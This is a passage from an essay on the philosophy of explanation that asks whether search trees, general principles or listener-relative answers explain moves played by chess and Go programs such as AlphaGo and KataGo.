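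A simple game shows what critics find lacking in such proofs. Two players take turns placing dominoes on an empty 8-by-8 board, each domino covering two free neighbouring squares, and a player who can't place one loses. The second player can always win. The first player has 112 opening moves and at least 98 moves after each reply, so a proof by cases has over 10,000 lines by the first player's second move. In a much shorter proof, the second player answers each domino with its mirror image through the centre of the board. No domino overlaps its own image, so whenever the first player can move, the second can too.

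Defenders of the tree reply that the critics confuse explanation with comprehension. The mirroring rule determines a reply to every move, so anyone who knows it can write out any line of a complete proof tree. By Railton's measure, the rule explains so well because it conveys the whole tree in one sentence. Defenders hold that the result has the same reason whether it is shown by the tree or by the rule, and that the rule only makes that reason easier to grasp. If no short rule exists for the 549-move win, the long tree is still a complete explanation of it.

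This is a good reply, but the rule also shows what would happen on other boards. It works on a 10-by-10 board too. If one side is even and the other odd, the first player wins by covering the two central squares and mirroring from then on. A tree for the 8-by-8 board shows what would happen if a player had moved differently, but not what would happen on a different board. Páez cites philosophers who equate understanding with the ability to answer "what if" questions like these. A chess player may want to know, for example, whether a position would still be won if a pawn stood one square further back, and the tree for the original position doesn't show that.

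### The price of each answer

If the search tree is the explanation, a person can have a complete explanation on her hard disk and understand nothing. Two trees that prove the same result also explain it equally well on this view, even if one follows a rule and the other has no pattern. For most moves that people ask about, the view implies that an explanation exists but that nobody can compare a commentator's remarks with it. A remark about move 37 may then explain something, but people can only have evidence that it does.

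Those who hold that checking cases never explains a result must accept the possibility, at least as strange, that the 549-move win holds for no reason beyond the cases, even though it follows from a few pages of rules that people wrote. They could say that there is an undiscovered reason, but they have no evidence for that.

Critics of this view also need to say what happens as trees get shorter. If three lines explain a mate in two but a million and a half don't explain a mate in five, the difference seems to lie in the reader's patience. Defenders complain that critics confuse this with whether the tree explains the move. Critics can answer that even the mate in two is explained by a feature its lines share, such as a king with no free square. But composers of chess problems often make each defence allow a different mate, and a solver who has seen three such lines with nothing in common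 doesn't usually still ask why the first move works.

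## The view that only general principles explain

Suppose White has a pawn on a4, four moves from becoming a queen, and a king too far away to help. Black's king is on f5, and it is Black's turn. An experienced player sees, without working through the moves, that Black's king can catch the pawn. She pictures a square with one side running from the pawn to the last rank, a4 to a8, and the opposite side on the e-file. If Black's king can step into that square on its turn, it catches the pawn. It can do this from f5, but from g5 it would arrive one move late.

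Ignoring White's king, the pawn can stand on 48 squares and Black's king on 63, and either player may be on move, which makes 6,048 cases. The rule covers practically all of them, with an adjustment for a pawn that can still advance two squares at once. A player can also use it to work out what would happen in a neighbouring position, which the tree for a single position doesn't show. With the pawn on a3, for example, the square would be larger, and the king could catch the pawn from g5 after all.

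On the view that only general principles explain, Black's king move works because of this rule, and the individual moves only confirm it. An explanation has to cover many positions and be much shorter than the tree. A chess problem whose three variations end in unrelated mates therefore has a proof but no explanation.

### Counting patterns of argument

The best-known philosophical defence of this idea is Philip Kitcher's theory of unification, which he first set out in *Explanatory Unification* in 1981. His basic unit is the argument pattern. A pattern has sentences with letters in place of particular terms, instructions for filling in the letters, and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. For the pawn, one sentence might be "The pawn is on P, the king is on K, and Black is to move", with the instruction that P and K must name squares.

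According to Prasetya, a set of argument patterns explains well when it yields a wide range of conclusions, uses few kinds of premise, and tightly restricts what may replace the letters in the patterns. Kitcher calls the last requirement stringency. It rules out trivial unification by patterns such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", which fits countless arguments that have nothing else in common. The chess comment "the move is good because it improves White's position" has the same flaw, since it fits every good move only because a commentator may count anything as an improvement.

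Prasetya uses the theory against Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that complexity never stops something from being an explanation. If explaining is unifying, complexity matters because an explanation improves with the variety of things it explains and worsens with the number of premises it needs. Joining a thousand premises with "and" to count them as one is, for Prasetya, a logical trick. But a principle can be hard to learn and still explain just as well. The Schrödinger equation demands more mathematics than Newton's law of gravitation, and nobody counts that against it as an explanation. By the same reasoning, a principle of Go that only professionals could follow might be a first-rate explanation.

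But the search tree also does well on Kitcher's tests. Backward induction only repeats two patterns, and its filling instructions are strict, because only positions one legal move away may replace the letters. Kitcher counts kinds of premise and ignores how often a derivation reuses them, so a proof that applies the two patterns 10³⁰ times is as unified as one that applies them twice. So his theory doesn't show that the rule of the square explains and a tree doesn't. Shaffer, in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, objects more broadly that Kitcher misunderstands how reduction relates to understanding.

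### Compression that a person can use

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* offers a theory closer to what chess teachers seem to want. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who prepared for an exam by memorising an entire proof that a logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers the proof's outline and some general methods, and rebuilds the rest.

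For Wilkenfeld, understanding is this ability. One person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context.

The definition shares Kitcher's central idea but adds that people must be able to work with the description. Logicians can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke. This system has fewer basic terms than the usual one with "and", "or" and "not", and is more unified by that measure, yet most students find it harder to understand. Wilkenfeld's theory accounts for the difference, because most people would have to memorize the shorter system and could do little with it.

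This also settles the case of the tablebase owner, who by Railton's standard thoroughly understands a win in 549 moves. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button starts a program understands little. People who use computers well can still understand a great deal, because they know roughly what result to expect, can set up the calculation, and remember what it showed. A player who looks up fifty rook endings and remembers which ones are drawn understands rook endings better than she did before.

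To measure compression, Wilkenfeld borrows a method from statistics called minimum description length. The total length of a description is

L = L(rule) + L(data given the rule)

The second term is whatever one still has to write down once the rule is known, including its exceptions. A plain list of the 6,048 pawn positions needs 6,048 bits, one for each position, to record caught or not caught. Suppose a rough rule takes 300 bits to state and gives the wrong answer in 20 cases. Thirteen bits are enough to pick out any one case, so the rule and its exceptions take 300 + 20 × 13 = 560 bits, less than a tenth of the list. The rule stops saving space only when it has more than 442 exceptions, about 7 percent of the cases.

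Short descriptions are also less likely to fit accidents in the data. A complicated curve through every point of noisy data usually predicts the next point worse than a simple curve that misses some of them. This benefit matters less for tablebase values, which contain no noise, than for a player who studies twenty of a program's recommendations and tries to guess what they have in common.

### A perfect Go player in a few pages

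Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ask how far anyone could compress the knowledge needed for perfect Go. They start with an imaginary program called OmegaGo, which is nothing more than a table giving one perfect move for every legal position. There are about 2.082 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Each entry needs 573 bits for the stones, 9 for a point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture, 1 for whose turn it is and 9 for the perfect move, or 592 bits in all. The whole table takes

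2.082 × 10¹⁷⁰ × 592 ≈ 1.23 × 10¹⁷³ bits

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Leela Zero's network, by comparison, takes up about 90 megabytes.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen then ask for the shortest program that gives the same moves as the table. Its length is the table's Kolmogorov complexity. A program that searches every continuation and picks the best move fits on a few pages and plays exactly as OmegaGo does. It needs far less memory than the table but takes an enormous amount of time.

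Perfect Go can be described in a few pages, so by length alone it is extremely compressible. But those pages contain little beyond the rules and the instruction to search, and reading them would not help anyone understand move 37. If a short description were enough, every move in Go would already be explained, so the time needed to apply a principle has to count as well.

In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A short search program plays it perfectly, but with ten heaps of up to 1,000 objects it may have to search about 3 × 10²³ positions, even if it ignores the order of the heaps. A player can also play perfectly by using a rule based on writing each heap as a sum of different powers of two. If every power appears an even number of times across all the heaps, the player to move is losing.

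In Nim, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 can be written as the sums of powers of two 2 + 1, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. Each power appears twice, so the player to move loses. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the 1 appears three times, and taking one object from any heap wins because each power then appears twice. A person can apply this rule to ten heaps on paper in a few minutes. The search program is also short and always agrees with the rule, but only the rule is useful to a person.

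It is harder to say how much weight to give time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. That is far too lenient for Go, because a search that needs one step for each legal position would add only about 566 bits, less than a single entry in OmegaGo's table. A fixed limit makes more sense for people, such as what a player can do in the minutes she has for a move, or what a student can do in an evening's study.

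Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had a similar concern. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) held that what a machine learns should be intelligible to the user, as well as meeting the usual demands such as accuracy and speed. He used the term "human window" for the region where people can follow a machine's knowledge. van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, connect the idea to the trade-off between time and memory in chess endings. People can't remember a huge table or carry out a huge search, so both fall outside the window.

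| Way to play Go perfectly | Length | Work for one move |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaGo's table | 1.23 × 10¹⁷³ bits | One lookup |
| Search of every continuation | A few pages | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, if it visits each once |
| Principles a person could use | Small enough to remember | Minutes; nobody knows whether such principles exist |

### Moves with no shorter reason

In 1977 the computer scientist Kenneth Thompson presented a program that played the ending of queen against rook perfectly. According to *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985), Thompson lacked a complete set of rules for the ending, so he had the machine work out what to do in each of four million positions and store the results in a table. The table shows that Thompson didn't need a complete set of rules, but it doesn't show that such a set is impossible.

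Some single moves are just as hard to explain. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) describes a position that could have arisen in a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force mate in 99 moves, but the only winning first move is to shift the king one square sideways, from f2 to g2. The post calls this "a move neither of us understands". It gives no check and doesn't advance the pawn that White needs to promote.

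If no usable principle covers that king move, then on the view that only principles explain, there is no explanation of why the move is good, and it can't be shown to be good by anything shorter than the tree. Mathematicians similarly accept that some true statements about numbers may have no short proof.

Showing that no principle exists is nearly hopeless, because any of the roughly 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits might encode a good rule. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite a proof that finding the winner of an arbitrary Go position is PSPACE-hard, which means most computer scientists expect no fast general method for it as the board grows. This helps only partly, because the proof establishes nothing definite about the 19-by-19 board and concerns arbitrary positions. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suggest that a perfect player starting from an empty board might be able to avoid the difficult positions.

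They also argue that if people can never catch up with the programs, either human cleverness has a built-in limit or Go knowledge can't be compressed. These two possibilities are hard to separate once we count the time needed to apply a principle. A principle that takes a machine one second to apply and a person a thousand years compresses the game only for the machine. The current gap between people and programs also doesn't show that the useful principles have run out, since researchers have already extracted some from AlphaZero that chess grandmasters could learn.

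Most good explanations of moves combine a little searching with a principle. Suppose White exchanges rooks and Black can recapture in two ways, but after either one White's pawn runs and Black's king is outside the square, too far away to catch it. The teacher needs two short lines to show that Black can't avoid this race, and the rule of the square to explain why the pawn gets through. Without the rule, the teacher would have to continue every line until the pawn promoted and then show that the new queen wins.

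Players also use plans to compress a game. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines*, write that nobody can memorise all the good moves, because there are too many and each depends on the stones around it. They compare a plan to a scientific hypothesis. A player decides what she wants to achieve, looks for moves that would achieve it, and tries to refute them from the opponent's side. The plan "keep White's group weak while building the centre" can make sense of twenty moves.

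Unlike the rule of the square, which covers one kind of move in many games, a plan of this kind covers many moves in one game. If an explanation must apply to many positions that have never occurred in the same game, the plan is at best a borderline case. Kitcher notes a similar problem with historical narratives, which people accept as explanations although nobody can turn them into deductions from general laws. An account of how Black's group came under attack on move 40 and died on move 90 is such a narrative, and it seems to explain Black's loss without stating any principle.

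### Principles with exceptions

Most principles that players use are false if taken literally. Even the rule of the square can fail when there are other pawns. In a 1921 study by Richard Réti, White's king is two moves too late to catch Black's pawn, yet White draws. The king approaches along a diagonal that also brings it closer to White's own pawn, and Black has to use moves to stop that pawn. The rule is true if it is limited to positions with no other pawns.

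Go principles seldom have such tidy conditions. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say that masters passed on certain principles for generations because no one was strong and persistent enough to disprove them. One was the conventional objection to a fifth-line shoulder hit, which move 37 broke. Another was not to invade early at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from two adjacent edges cross, when the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point. The invader gains a small territory in the corner, and the opponent gains a wall facing an almost empty board. From 2017, professionals saw later versions of AlphaGo invade there early and soon did the same.

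The old warning was wrong as a general rule, but the reason behind it was partly right, because a solid wall is worth more when the board is empty. Older textbook writers overlooked, among other things, that the invader could skip a customary second-line exchange that had helped make the wall solid. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen see a growing habit of copying the programs' moves without understanding them, and suspect that this is a new dogma replacing the old one.

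GnuGo's programmers tried to write all the exceptions down. They built a database of patterns, small arrangements of stones with a recommended move, and whenever they found a tactical mistake, they added a pattern to correct it. In time the patterns began to interfere with one another in ways nobody had predicted, and adding one could make the program weaker. A thousand patterns form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Some patterns also matched positions where the recommended move didn't work.

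GnuGo's troubles are evidence against one kind of principle, the strict local rule that applies wherever its pattern appears. A professional who knows the same pattern also has some sense of when to ignore it. But Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe Go knowledge as a large collection of small skills that are hard to put into words. If they are right, much of what a professional knows about when to ignore a pattern isn't a principle she could state, so her judgment only partly supports the view that principles explain.

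By the description-length formula, a rule that fails in 20 cases out of 6,048 still saves most of the space, so exceptions don't make a principle worthless. But that saving is measured over the whole set of cases, and someone who asks about a move wants to know about one position. A principle with exceptions may truly explain a move, but only where the principle holds, and usually only a search can show that a position isn't one of the exceptions, as with the rook sacrifice against an unsheltered king.

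### Can a falsehood explain?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends inexact principles more boldly, arguing that a statement everyone knows to be false can still convey understanding. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules took up no room and didn't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but Elgin thinks the law helps people understand real gases by highlighting something those gases share with the imaginary one.

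Chess beginners learn a similar falsehood, that a knight is worth three pawns and a rook is worth five. No piece has a fixed value. But a beginner who knows these numbers can see why giving up a rook for a knight is usually a mistake, and can apply this to positions she has never seen.

Philosophers who require truth think the false part of an explanation contributes nothing to understanding. Wilkenfeld names Kareem Khalifa and Moti Mizrahi among them and finds their arguments at least moderately convincing, though he would drop the accuracy requirement from his own definition if someone persuaded him otherwise. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also holds that a person must grasp a correct explanation to understand why something happens. On this view, the piece values help because they stand in for a true statement, roughly that in most positions the player with the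 rook has better chances than the player with the knight.

The true statement seems to preserve everything correct in the numbers, and a player who reads it also learns that there are exceptions. This supports those who require truth. Elgin's supporters can reply that nobody thinks in such careful terms during a game, and that five minus three is what a player can keep in mind. Wilkenfeld's definition partly supports each side, since it requires a description that is both short and accurate.

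Elgin's defence doesn't extend to the old warning about the 3-3 point, because Go teachers believed it. Chess teachers, by contrast, know that a rook isn't always worth five pawns, and they say so. A Go player who followed the warning in 2015 didn't know when to set it aside, and thought she understood something she had got wrong.

### What losing to a program shows

In *Chess and Antirealism*, Kahn draws a much broader conclusion from the strength of chess programs. He argues against scientific realism, the view that people can have justified beliefs about things nobody can observe directly, such as protons.

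1. The best human players can't beat the best chess programs.
2. If they can't, there is good reason to think that they don't understand how to make winning moves.
3. If they don't understand that, there is good reason to think that our best theories about unobservable things are wrong.
4. So there is good reason to think that those theories are wrong.

Kahn admits that the conclusion doesn't refute realism, since there may also be good reasons to accept it. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for chess, but Kahn doesn't assert it for Go, because in 2023 people beat leading Go programs with the encirclement method that exploits looping groups.

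The third premise relies on complexity. Kahn argues that if people can't master chess, they are unlikely to have mastered the universe, which is far more complex and whose rules they weren't given. But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to whether a short principle exists. Ten heaps in Nim allow about 3 × 10²³ positions, and a schoolchild can learn the rule that determines which player can win from any of them. Ten litres of air contain a comparable number of molecules, and a one-line law gives their pressure to a good approximation. Chess might therefore be harder to reduce to short principles than much of physics.

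The second premise concerns explanations of moves. Kahn defines a winning move as one that starts a sequence leading with growing inevitability to a win. Since nobody has solved chess, he takes actual results as the best evidence of which moves those are. He argues that human insight leads to different moves from the programs', because otherwise people would win or at least draw. People also can't carry out the programs' calculations, so he concludes that they can't explain the programs' moves, which are the ones that win. He adds that people don't even know how AlphaZero arrives at its scores.

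One objection is that calculators multiply better than people do, yet nobody concludes that people don't understand multiplication. Kahn replies with an estimate from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A person takes about 100 seconds to add or multiply two thirteen-digit numbers, so a machine doing a trillion such operations a second can finish in three hours what would take a person the age of the universe. At that scale, Kahn thinks, being able to do each step no longer amounts to understanding the whole. Understanding why a move wins requires saying how it gains material or improves the position, which can't be read off the arithmetic.

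This reply is sound, but it weakens his second premise. If calculating isn't understanding, losing to a better calculator doesn't show a lack of understanding. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011) argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. A grandmaster may search less well than her opponent and still know why most of her moves are good.

Small differences in reliability can also produce lopsided results. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and a single serious mistake loses it. A player who finds an adequate move 98 percent of the time gets through without a mistake in

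0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

of her games. A program that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time gets through in about 96 percent. The program will win the match easily, although the player chose well on 39 moves out of 40 and may have been able to explain most of them. Human and machine choices needn't differ often for people to keep losing. Even in the game that made AlphaGo famous, Lee's answer to move 37 was the one KataGo rates best.

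Kahn's best illustration is a pair of ordinary ten-year-olds playing chess in 1972. A grandmaster watching them could fairly say that neither understands how to make winning moves, even if one always beats the other. Kahn says that programs are now to grandmasters what the grandmaster was to the children. McCoy's *Understanding the Progress of Science* offers some support for reading results this way, since it treats success at solving problems as a measure of how much someone understands.

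If understanding comes in degrees, however, the grandmaster's remark is a comparison with her own standard. Wilkenfeld says that he understands elementary logic when the question is who should teach it, but might not if the other candidate were one of the great logicians of the last century. One of the ten-year-olds may know why a rook and king can force mate against a bare king, and she still knows it when a stronger player arrives. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, also argues that accuracy and ability are separate scales for judging understanding. A match result reflects both, along with speed, memory and stamina.

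Results in Go can be an unreliable test of understanding. Before 2022 nobody could beat KataGo, so by Kahn's reasoning there was good reason to think that people didn't understand winning moves in Go. Then an expert learned to beat a top-ranked bot by encirclement. He had learned about one weakness, but his understanding of ordinary openings and endgames can hardly have changed. Kahn could answer that a trick against one program isn't a winning move in his sense, but then losses to one program are also weaker evidence than he needs.

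The second premise is true in a narrower form. Even the best players don't understand some winning moves, such as the king move from f2 to g2. The evidence is that players who know from a tablebase that the move wins still can't say what it achieves, or tell whether the same idea would work with the pawn one square further back. Match results have little bearing on this.

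## The view that an explanation answers a particular listener's question

In the Lichess discussion of the knight move to c3, five lines explained why White shouldn't take the rook, but they didn't help the member whose program rated a bishop check higher. A beginner tempted by the rook and a member tempted by the bishop check could both ask why the knight move is good, but they would be comparing it with different moves. On the view that an explanation answers a listener's question, the knight move has a different explanation for each comparison, and which one a listener needs depends on what she already knows.

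### Why this move rather than that one

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). For him a why-question has three parts. The topic P is the statement that the asker wants explained. The contrast class X contains P and the alternatives she has in mind. The relevance relation R settles what kind of fact counts as a reason. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" asks one thing if the alternative is that Eve ate it, and another if the alternative is that Adam ate a pear. An answer has the form

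P, rather than the other members of X, because A

and it claims that P and A are true, that the other members of X are false, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. If one of the alternatives is true as well, the question rests on a mistake and the right response is to say so.

A chess ending shows how much an explanation depends on the alternative being considered. White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Of White's six legal moves, only moving the king to e6 wins. Black's king must then step to one side, and White's king moves to the other side, where it protects the pawn all the way to promotion.

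Why move the king to e6 rather than push the pawn there? After the push, Black's king goes to d8. If the pawn advances again, it gives check, and Black's king returns to e8. White can then protect the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which leaves Black without a legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

Someone might ask why White should move the king to e6 rather than c7. On c7, the king would be too far from the pawn, and Black's king would come to e7 and soon capture it. Stalemate is irrelevant to this question. This answer and the one about stalemate are both true and concern the same winning move, but neither would satisfy someone who had asked the other question.

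### Move 37 for four listeners

A beginner looking at move 37 may wonder why AlphaGo didn't put the stone near the edge, where she can count the points it surrounds. An answer for her is that White gets territory at the edge, while Black gets a wall facing the centre that can be worth as much later.

A club player knows about that trade, so she learns nothing from the beginner's answer. She is asking why Black chose this move over any ordinary one that doesn't give White three rows. She needs to know what Black gains here that it wouldn't usually gain. Kierulf, for example, claims that the stone makes moves 15 and 29 work together.

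A professional Go player can see how those stones relate. She might ask why P10 is better than the quieter move she would have played, and want to see the few lines of play that show the difference. She might also ask why AlphaGo was right to play P10 without first making the exchange that KataGo recommends. If KataGo's evaluations are correct, that question has a false premise, as does any question about why P10 is better than the other moves that KataGo rates about equal to it. Commentators who offer a reason anyway are explaining a difference that probably doesn't exist.

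Another engine needs different information. If it rates P10 too low, it can use the position, perhaps 20 moves ahead, where its estimate goes wrong. The explanation can be long, because the engine can check a hundred thousand lines, but a remark about walls gives it nothing to search. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, suggests that explaining in practice has the form "x explains y to z". He imagines one Go program, Leela, explaining a sacrifice to another, Fine Art.

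It is doubtful whether Fine Art could be a listener in the full sense. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that no current or near-future algorithm has practical understanding, which he describes as made up of skills that the agent is responsible for having. If explaining must produce this kind of understanding, Leela would only be correcting Fine Art's estimate.

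### What the listener already knows

The philosopher Peter Achinstein made understanding part of the definition of explaining in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983). He treated explaining as something a speaker does with words, like warning or promising. "Your king has no pawns in front of it" can be a warning during a game and an explanation afterwards. On his definition, a teacher explains why a move is good when she says something with the intention of making this understandable by getting her listener to know that what she said is a correct answer.

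On Achinstein's account, the speaker must believe her answer, but it need not be true. The grandmaster who wrote that every defence to the sacrifice fails therefore did explain the sacrifice to his readers, although incorrectly. Hempel and Oppenheim would say that he never had an explanation. Achinstein's account also makes it hard for a program to explain anything. A program that displays a variation presumably intends nothing by it, so the teacher who passes the variation on does the explaining.

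In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) make explanation depend on the listener without mentioning anyone's intentions. In an example they borrow, a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows what asbestos does needs to hear about the job.

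Their definition starts from the set of situations that the listener considers possible. In the version that Halpern (2024) sets out in *Mathematical Explanations*, a fact A explains P to her if it meets four conditions, given here in simplified form:

1. Wherever A and P both hold, at least part of A belongs to a cause of P.
2. In every situation she considers possible, making A true would make P true.
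3. No smaller part of A would do the same work.
4. She considers it possible that A and P are both true.

The explanation is nontrivial if she could know P and still doubt A.

Suppose a player learns from a program that a rook move wins. She can think of two possible reasons, either of which would be enough: the move threatens mate, or it attacks a queen that has no safe square. "The queen has no safe square" then explains the win to her. If she had already noticed the trapped queen, she would have learned nothing from the same true sentence. A beginner who has noticed it may still need to learn that a queen is worth far more than a rook.

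Sometimes a win depends on two facts together. Halpern and Pearl describe a forest fire that took two arsonists to start, where naming one only makes people ask who the other was. Similarly, a player who hears that Black's king has no free square will ask why Black can't capture the piece that gives check.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the definition to "rather than" questions, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still makes explanation relative to what an agent knows. But a problem that Halpern raises about mathematics also arises when the definition is applied to games. Mathematical facts hold in every situation these models allow, so the listener counts as knowing all of them already, and none of them can explain anything to her. The same would be true of a chess player who knows the rules and can see the board, because the result follows from the rules and the position.

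Halpern's remedy is to let the listener consider impossible situations, such as one in which a certain prime number isn't prime. A chess player could then consider it possible that Black has a defence, even if the rules imply there is none. This seems right for games, where people ask about moves because they can't see everything the rules imply.

One of his examples asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. A calculation answers it:

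62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373

Another answer is that 4373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by a theorem of Fermat's every such prime is the sum of two squares. Halpern calls the theorem arguably the better explanation, at least for people who know it. The calculation is like a line from a search tree, and the theorem like a general principle. If Halpern is right, which of those two views is correct may depend on the listener.

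### One insight among fifty

DecodeChess is an online service that turns Stockfish's output into ordinary sentences. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and co-author of a book on AlphaZero's games, said in a 2022 interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* that the service produces one very good insight and "about fifty other insights that are not at all relevant".

Suppose all 51 statements are true but only one answers the reader's question. If she can't tell which, she has about a 2 percent chance of picking it at random. Some of the other 50 may not answer her question because she already knows them, and others because they would be just as true after the alternative move she has in mind. For example, "White's bishop is active" doesn't explain why White should move the knight rather than the rook if the bishop is equally active either way.

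By Railton's standard, a page of such statements conveys a good deal of the ideal text, and each true sentence conveys more of it. Sadler's complaint counts against using that standard to judge how well an explanation helps a player. Stuart makes the general point by saying that standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history.

Sadler gets better answers by a slower method. He has engines play many games from a position under different conditions and looks for what the results have in common, for instance that one side has to exchange queens. He thinks tools that flag obvious blunders are enough for very weak players. Top players rarely make such blunders, so they learn little from the tools. In a world championship match, a player's assistants, called seconds, have to turn the engine's output into something the player can remember and use against a human opponent.

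A program could also let the listener name the alternative. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025), on the kind of search that AlphaGo used, mentions a method that answers logical queries about the search tree. A player could use such a method to ask what goes wrong after the move she wanted to play. The answer would give only the opponent's reply that refutes her move, if the search found one.

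It would still be hard for a Go program to satisfy every reasonable demand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its output. Its users should be able to understand these, and these should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also work only within the limits of its knowledge.

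KataGo outputs a number and a variation as evidence. But an account of its choice that a club player could follow would leave out nearly everything that produced the choice, and she could not understand a complete one. KataGo also breaks the principle about limits when it reports a 99 percent chance of winning just before it loses a ring of stones. A program that weighs five facts about a loan applicant might satisfy all four principles, but a program whose choice depends on the whole board and thousands of positions seems unlikely to.

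### Suggesting a move and judging it

Park thinks the design of AlphaGo's successors may have made explanation harder. He relies on a distinction, drawn by some philosophers, between abduction, which produces hypotheses, and inference to the best explanation, which judges which hypothesis is best. Other philosophers often treat the two as the same thing. Park compares abduction to AlphaGo's policy network, which suggested moves, and inference to the best explanation to its value network, which judged positions.

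In one position from AlphaGo's 2015 match against Fan Hui, the policy and value networks favoured different moves. The policy network gave 60 percent to a move that secured territory and would probably keep the initiative, 35 percent to an invasion of the lower right corner, and less than 1 percent to each other move. The value network rated the invasion highest, at 54 percent, with many other moves at 50. Park and his colleagues thought that most players, even advanced ones, would choose the policy network's top move without serious thought.

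These numbers help identify a good question for a human listener: why invade rather than make the move most people would make? A policy trained on human games can predict which alternative she probably has in mind. But the numbers don't answer the question, because 54 percent means only that the invasion seems better. Park suggests elsewhere that AlphaGo could explain a move to its opponent with a graph of win probabilities, but such a graph would also show only that the move seems better.

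In 2017 DeepMind combined the two networks into one for AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better, and the program gained about 600 Elo points, a lead that implies an expected score of about 97 percent. Park rejects the possible accusation that DeepMind made its program less explainable on purpose, since a single network may still both form ideas and judge them. But he takes the small loss in prediction as a sign that something useful was lost, and wants researchers to consider separate networks again.

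The case for this is weak. The loss was slight, and predicting a move isn't the same as explaining it. Combined networks still have separate outputs for policy and value, so a user can still compare a suggested move with the evaluation of the position. The networks share only the calculation behind those outputs, which nobody could read in the older networks either. Park admits that he assumed, without proof, that AlphaGo was more explainable than its successors.

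### Aiming at understanding

Páez argues that we should ask whether people understand a system rather than what counts as an explanation of it. He thinks people show understanding when they can say what would have happened if something had been different, or when they can repair the system, profit from it or exploit it. By this test, the expert who learned to beat KataGo by encircling its stones understood something about KataGo, whether or not he could say why its network misjudges rings.

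Páez accepts that people can reach understanding through a simplified model that is strictly false. A short list of rules that agreed with KataGo in most openings would be such a model. If the list matched KataGo everywhere, it would replace the program, so a useful simplification has to be wrong somewhere. Páez requires only that the model be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he borrows from Elgin.

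People may have to settle for this if Fazi (2020) is right. She argues in *Beyond Human* that programs such as AlphaGo Zero follow procedures that humans currently have no adequate way to represent. That would limit what anyone could be told about the program, but a teacher could still say correctly what a stone does on the board.

Páez also reports a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which some participants saw only statements about what would have changed a computer system's advice. They were no better than participants without explanations at identifying the deciding factor or at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. The experiment wasn't about board games, and it tested explanations of a system rather than of moves, but it suggests that a person can get a correct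 answer to "why this rather than that?" and be unable to use it in the next case.

### Can anything count as relevant?

In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory lets anything explain anything. The theory puts no limit on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements, P and A, one can add some false alternatives to P, choose a relation that holds between A and P, and count A as an answer to the question "Why P?" Their example was an astrologer who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars and planets at his birth. In the same way, a Go fan could explain that the move at P10 was good because the match took place in Seoul.

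Van Fraassen can say that scientific explanations use only the kinds of relevance that accepted science recognises, which excludes the astrologer. But he grades answers partly by how probable they are given accepted beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong. Go pupils in 2015 who were warned against early 3-3 invasions because they give the opponent a solid wall would have found that reason relevant and convincing, and they would have learned something false. Because a false answer can satisfy a listener as much as a true one, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, want mathematical guarantees so that players learn verifiable knowledge instead of "specious intuitive analysis".

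Defenders can reply that the listener only selects the question and that the game fixes the answer. For two moves m and n from the same position, let

D = v(position after m) − v(position after n)

where v is the value under perfect play. A fact is relevant to "why m rather than n?" if changing that fact would change D. In the king and pawn ending, D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether the alternative to the king move to e6 is the pawn push or the king move to c7. If stalemate counted as a loss for the player without a move, the push would win too and D would fall to 0 for that comparison. For the move to c7 it would stay at 0.5, because White would still lose the pawn. So the stalemate rule is relevant to one comparison and not to the other, whatever the listener thinks. Moving the match out of Seoul changes no values at all.

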